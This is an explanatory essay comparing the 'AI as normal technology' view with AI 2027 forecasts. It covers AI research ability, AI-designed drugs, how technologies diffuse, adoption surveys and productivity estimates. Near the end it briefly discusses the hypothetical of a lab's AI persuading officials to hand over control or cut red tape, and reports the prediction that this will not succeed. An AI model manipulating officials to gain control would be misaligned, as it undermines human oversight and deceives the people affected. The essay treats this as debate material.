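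Epoch AI set a tougher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which compared six recent models with what it would expect of an employee on tasks from its own work. None of the models met that standard on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. This closely resembles the herding that Narayanan and Kapoor describe among human AI researchers, who neglected neural networks for decades. The results also suggest that a shortage of good judgement still limits AI research, along with any shortage of chips.

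Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when AI starts to improve itself. The figures so far fit that prediction, but they also fit the opposing view of the AI Futures Project, which expects no sudden jump either. It argues that gradual change can still be steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but not something you would want to ski down.

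### What has AI done for drug development?

AI has shortened the part of drug development that consists mostly of thinking. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, reports that it chooses a molecule for the final tests before human trials in an average of 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. By the company's own figures, that saves one to three years. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the whole process can take up to 15 years. In a 15-year process, at least 11 years would remain even if this stage were instant.

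Insilico Medicine's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI identified the protein the drug acts on and designed the molecule. In an early trial, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but a trial with about eighteen patients in each group can't establish that the drug works. The Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, is due to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, so the first patient can't finish the course until September 2027.

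No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment from Takeda. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the agency's decision is due in mid-March. Not everyone would call zasocitinib an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

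Medical progress could be fast even if each trial stays slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote that fixed lags of a few years would delay a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. If companies ran ten times as many trials side by side, ten times as many drugs could eventually arrive, each taking as long as it does today. But the trials would need roughly ten times as many patients, which raises the social cost that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Running trials in parallel also doesn't help when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. Only a few year-long trials can run one after another in a decade, once you allow for recruitment and analysis.

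AI could do more by reducing the number of failures. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven in every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If AI could identify those drugs before trials began, the same number of Phase 1 trials would yield roughly fifteen times as many successful drugs, even if no trial became shorter.

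There is little evidence yet on whether it can. AI-designed drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau notes that the advantage might not last in later testing. Verge Genomics' AI-identified candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, so a good result there is little evidence that a drug treats the disease. That evidence has to come from later phases, and rentosertib's Phase 3 result can't arrive before late 2027.

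## How long do people, firms and regulators take to use what is invented?

After a drug passes its last trial, doctors still have to learn when to prescribe it and insurers have to agree to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that delays like these, which begin once an invention works, will slow AI's effects more than anything else.

### Why useful inventions spread slowly

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses electricity as its main precedent. It cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, which largely determined where the machines stood. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric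 motor gained little. The big gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. They also had to find new ways to control production, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Firms in many industries had to experiment to find out what worked.

Most office use of AI today resembles a factory replacing its steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the old layout. A lawyer may draft a filing in half the time and then wait just as long for a hearing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation or other external constraints hold up the rest. The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay, though, because using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding the workplace, and AI,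 unlike an electric motor, can help people design a better way of working.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety where mistakes are dangerous. For an earlier paper, they compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools used simple statistical formulas that were decades old. More complex machine learning was rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think this is mainly because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. Another possible reason is that complicated models don't predict people's lives much better than simple ones.

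Their example of a testing failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the American medical records company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In old records, those prescriptions gave away which patients had sepsis. On a ward, the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they noticed anything, so that information wasn't available yet. The failure is a good reason for hospitals to be careful with AI, but it is weaker evidence that they are careful, since they were already using the tool.

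Self-driving cars are a better test, because the technology now works. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. Its analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). California still barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

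A car that is safer than a human driver on average can still lose access to some roads because of a few strange mistakes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Waymo kept running on city streets, and its half a million rides a week are a lot for a technology that people often cite as a disappointment, though still a tiny fraction of American car journeys.

Unwritten knowledge inside organisations also makes products slower to build. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that give personalised advice about pesticides. It would have less need to do this if a model could learn how a business works from its documents. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI developers, and privacy rules can forbid it in health care. Still, once a tool works for one farmer, it can probably reach thousands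 of others much faster than it reached the first.

Regulation is the easiest of these limits to change. A legislature can remove a rule with one vote, but it could not have redesigned the factories that way. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, among the laws that enforce safety limits. The EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Hospitals and banks must still follow other rules and can still be sued.

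### How much do people use AI?

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading even now. The argument began with *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which found in an August 2024 survey that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. That was faster than the personal computer spread, which had reached 20% of people after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most people used AI so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also pointed out that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignored how many hours people spent on each.

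Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who worked on *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project in 2025. He argued that they were looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest would determine how quickly AI was adopted. Before a hospital could use a prediction tool of the 2010s, managers had to approve it, pay for it, connect it to their systems and train the staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and thought the figure matched what he saw among his own colleagues.

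Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribed their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

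The figures for doctors come from surveys that asked different questions, so neither refutes the other. The figure for thinking models gives Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less support than it appears to. They report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so much of the delay was due to an awkward product that a single release fixed.

Later surveys show AI use growing steadily from a low level. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a tracker that Bick, Blandin and Deming built to follow up their survey. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compares the bureau's results over the past year.

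| United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours that it assisted | 4.1% (around late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours that it saved | 1.6% (around late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms that used AI for any purpose | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

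The share of work hours that AI assists has grown by about half in under two years. AI will assist half of all work hours in about eight years if that share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, or in about 35 years if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points. The data so far fit either path, which may be why each side has become more confident as more evidence comes in.

AI use has spread widely across occupations, but it is still limited within them. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half for fewer than 3% of job tasks. Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it in October 2026. Kent Applied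 puts AI use in health care at 27.6%, slightly above the average for all firms, though this counts uses such as billing as well as treating patients.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three estimates from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three could be roughly right, since a few big firms employ many people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

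### Has it made anyone more productive?

Nine in ten of those executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI.

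OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. But two months later Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). He estimates that building data centres and the accompanying stock market boom have raised American GDP by about 0.6%. That increase comes from spending money on AI and from people feeling richer because of it, and would have happened even if nobody had used AI to get any work done.

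Workers report saving 2.2% of hours. If they had turned all of that time into extra work, output per hour would have risen by roughly 2%. In July, Furman guessed that AI had added only about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *Has AI really raised productivity?* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai. Workers may overestimate the time they save, spend it on something else, or save it on tasks that weren't delaying other work.

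Furman is still quite optimistic. He divides firms into those that have become less productive while they pay people to work out how to use AI, the majority that haven't adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% that have made large gains. He expects the other firms to follow. This split looks rather like the early years of electric factories, although a technology that never does much for productivity could produce the same figures at first.

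Furman's preferred forecast is that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which adds up to 28% over a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a century of progress multiplies productivity, measured slightly differently, by about three and a half. Furman doesn't assume that AI will reach research parity, so his forecast doesn't contradict theirs, but it gives an idea of how far an ordinary technological success would fall short of what they predict.

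### Could a few fast adopters change the world anyway?

These averages matter much less if a few users can transform the world without everyone else, as Alexander thinks AI labs, governments and militaries could. Labs face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can use each new model immediately. He expects them to start a software feedback loop and eventually produce AI capable enough to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

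Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also suspects that AI helped set President Trump's tariffs in April 2025, because four popular models recommended much the same formula when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denied it. He also points to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. In the *AI 2027* scenario, such contracts come only in late 2026.

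The evidence is strongest for the labs, where AI has already helped to roughly double the pace of some research at Anthropic. A government employee who uses AI every day could be using it to tidy up emails, and a signed contract is weak evidence of how soldiers use what it pays for. If Alexander is right about the tariffs, one short conversation with an AI would have affected the whole world economy, so hours of use can be a bad measure of importance. But the conversation would have mattered only because a president had the power to impose tariffs, and a staffer could have invented an equally bad formula without AI.

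Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a more careful version of the objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan. Cotra argued that automating every last job would take as long as the most cautious employers take to adopt AI, but that a single reckless or malicious user could cause the first disaster, and regulation won't hold back people who are already breaking the law. Cotra also worried that labs might use AI almost entirely for further research and put little effort into products, so the public would see few effects until very capable systems arrived all at once.

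Narayanan answered that the effects outside AI companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them. He and Kapoor think the bottlenecks lie outside, so an AI that redesigned its own software would still need patients for a drug trial and permission to build a factory. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a lab's AI couldn't simply talk officials into handing over control.

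Rules might not have to delay adoption. Officials often relax them for ordinary reasons, as the EU did with its requirements for high-risk AI, and a lab with a cure for cancer or a better missile defence could give them a stronger reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for obstacles such as the time a trial takes, but less well for rules and habits, which people can choose to change.

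Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that the boldest companies always set the pace, and think safety partly explains which developers of self-driving cars succeeded. Uber was notoriously lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving unit, while Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. But regulators and customers can penalise carelessness only if they see the accidents, and they would see little of what a lab did with AI in its own research.

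Their essay excludes militaries because the capabilities are classified and the dynamics are unusual. That is a reasonable limit on what they can study, but it leaves one of Alexander's three fast adopters out of their forecast, and rival armies have strong reasons to copy each other quickly. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. If outside bottlenecks were as firm as they argue, self-improvement wouldn't make much difference.

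### What would change their minds?

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

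This is the clearest test they have accepted, though it might come too late to help anyone prepare. *AI 2027* sets no equivalent condition for abandoning its view. Its team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, which would be very hard to reconcile with a late 2030s in which AI still couldn't reliably book a flight.

Both groups thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem proved them wrong about mathematics within about a year. They also expected people to still be doing most jobs, and the surveys so far contain no evidence against this.

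In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan named several things that would change his mind sooner. One was an AI that learned, purely or mostly in a lab, a real-world skill such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client. Another was an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights straight away would also be "a big shift" if it appeared in 2025 or 2026.

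Cotra suggested checking whether AI companies had begun to trust AI with purchasing decisions, large sums of money and the running of teams. Narayanan said that finding this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. This is perhaps the most useful test, because it could give a warning before the rest of the economy changed. A positive result would support Cotra's side even if most firms were still hardly using AI. Cotra and Narayanan both supported making companies more open about how they use their systems, since outsiders can't run the test without that information.

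They also agreed on a test, which is how much experience of real work AI needs to learn a job. Cotra thinks AI might practise on games, code and other simulations and then need little of it. If AI needed huge amounts of data from each job, Cotra would expect harms to appear first in smaller forms, with more chances to fix them.

### From predicting delays to removing them

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had become more interested in AI self-improvement, which they had hardly discussed in their 2025 essay. Kapoor and colleagues are starting a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and one of its four research aims is to measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, AI agents produced papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The researchers describe a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks whose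 answers are easy to check, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

They still hold the central claim of the 2025 essay, and they still want society to prepare for harm rather than rely on making AI models safe.

Their attitude to the delays has changed most. They criticise people who merely point out that clinical trials take years. They want to know whether simulations could replace some drug tests, and how regulators might work faster. Their forecast that AI will take decades to transform society therefore depends partly on how well their own reforms succeed.
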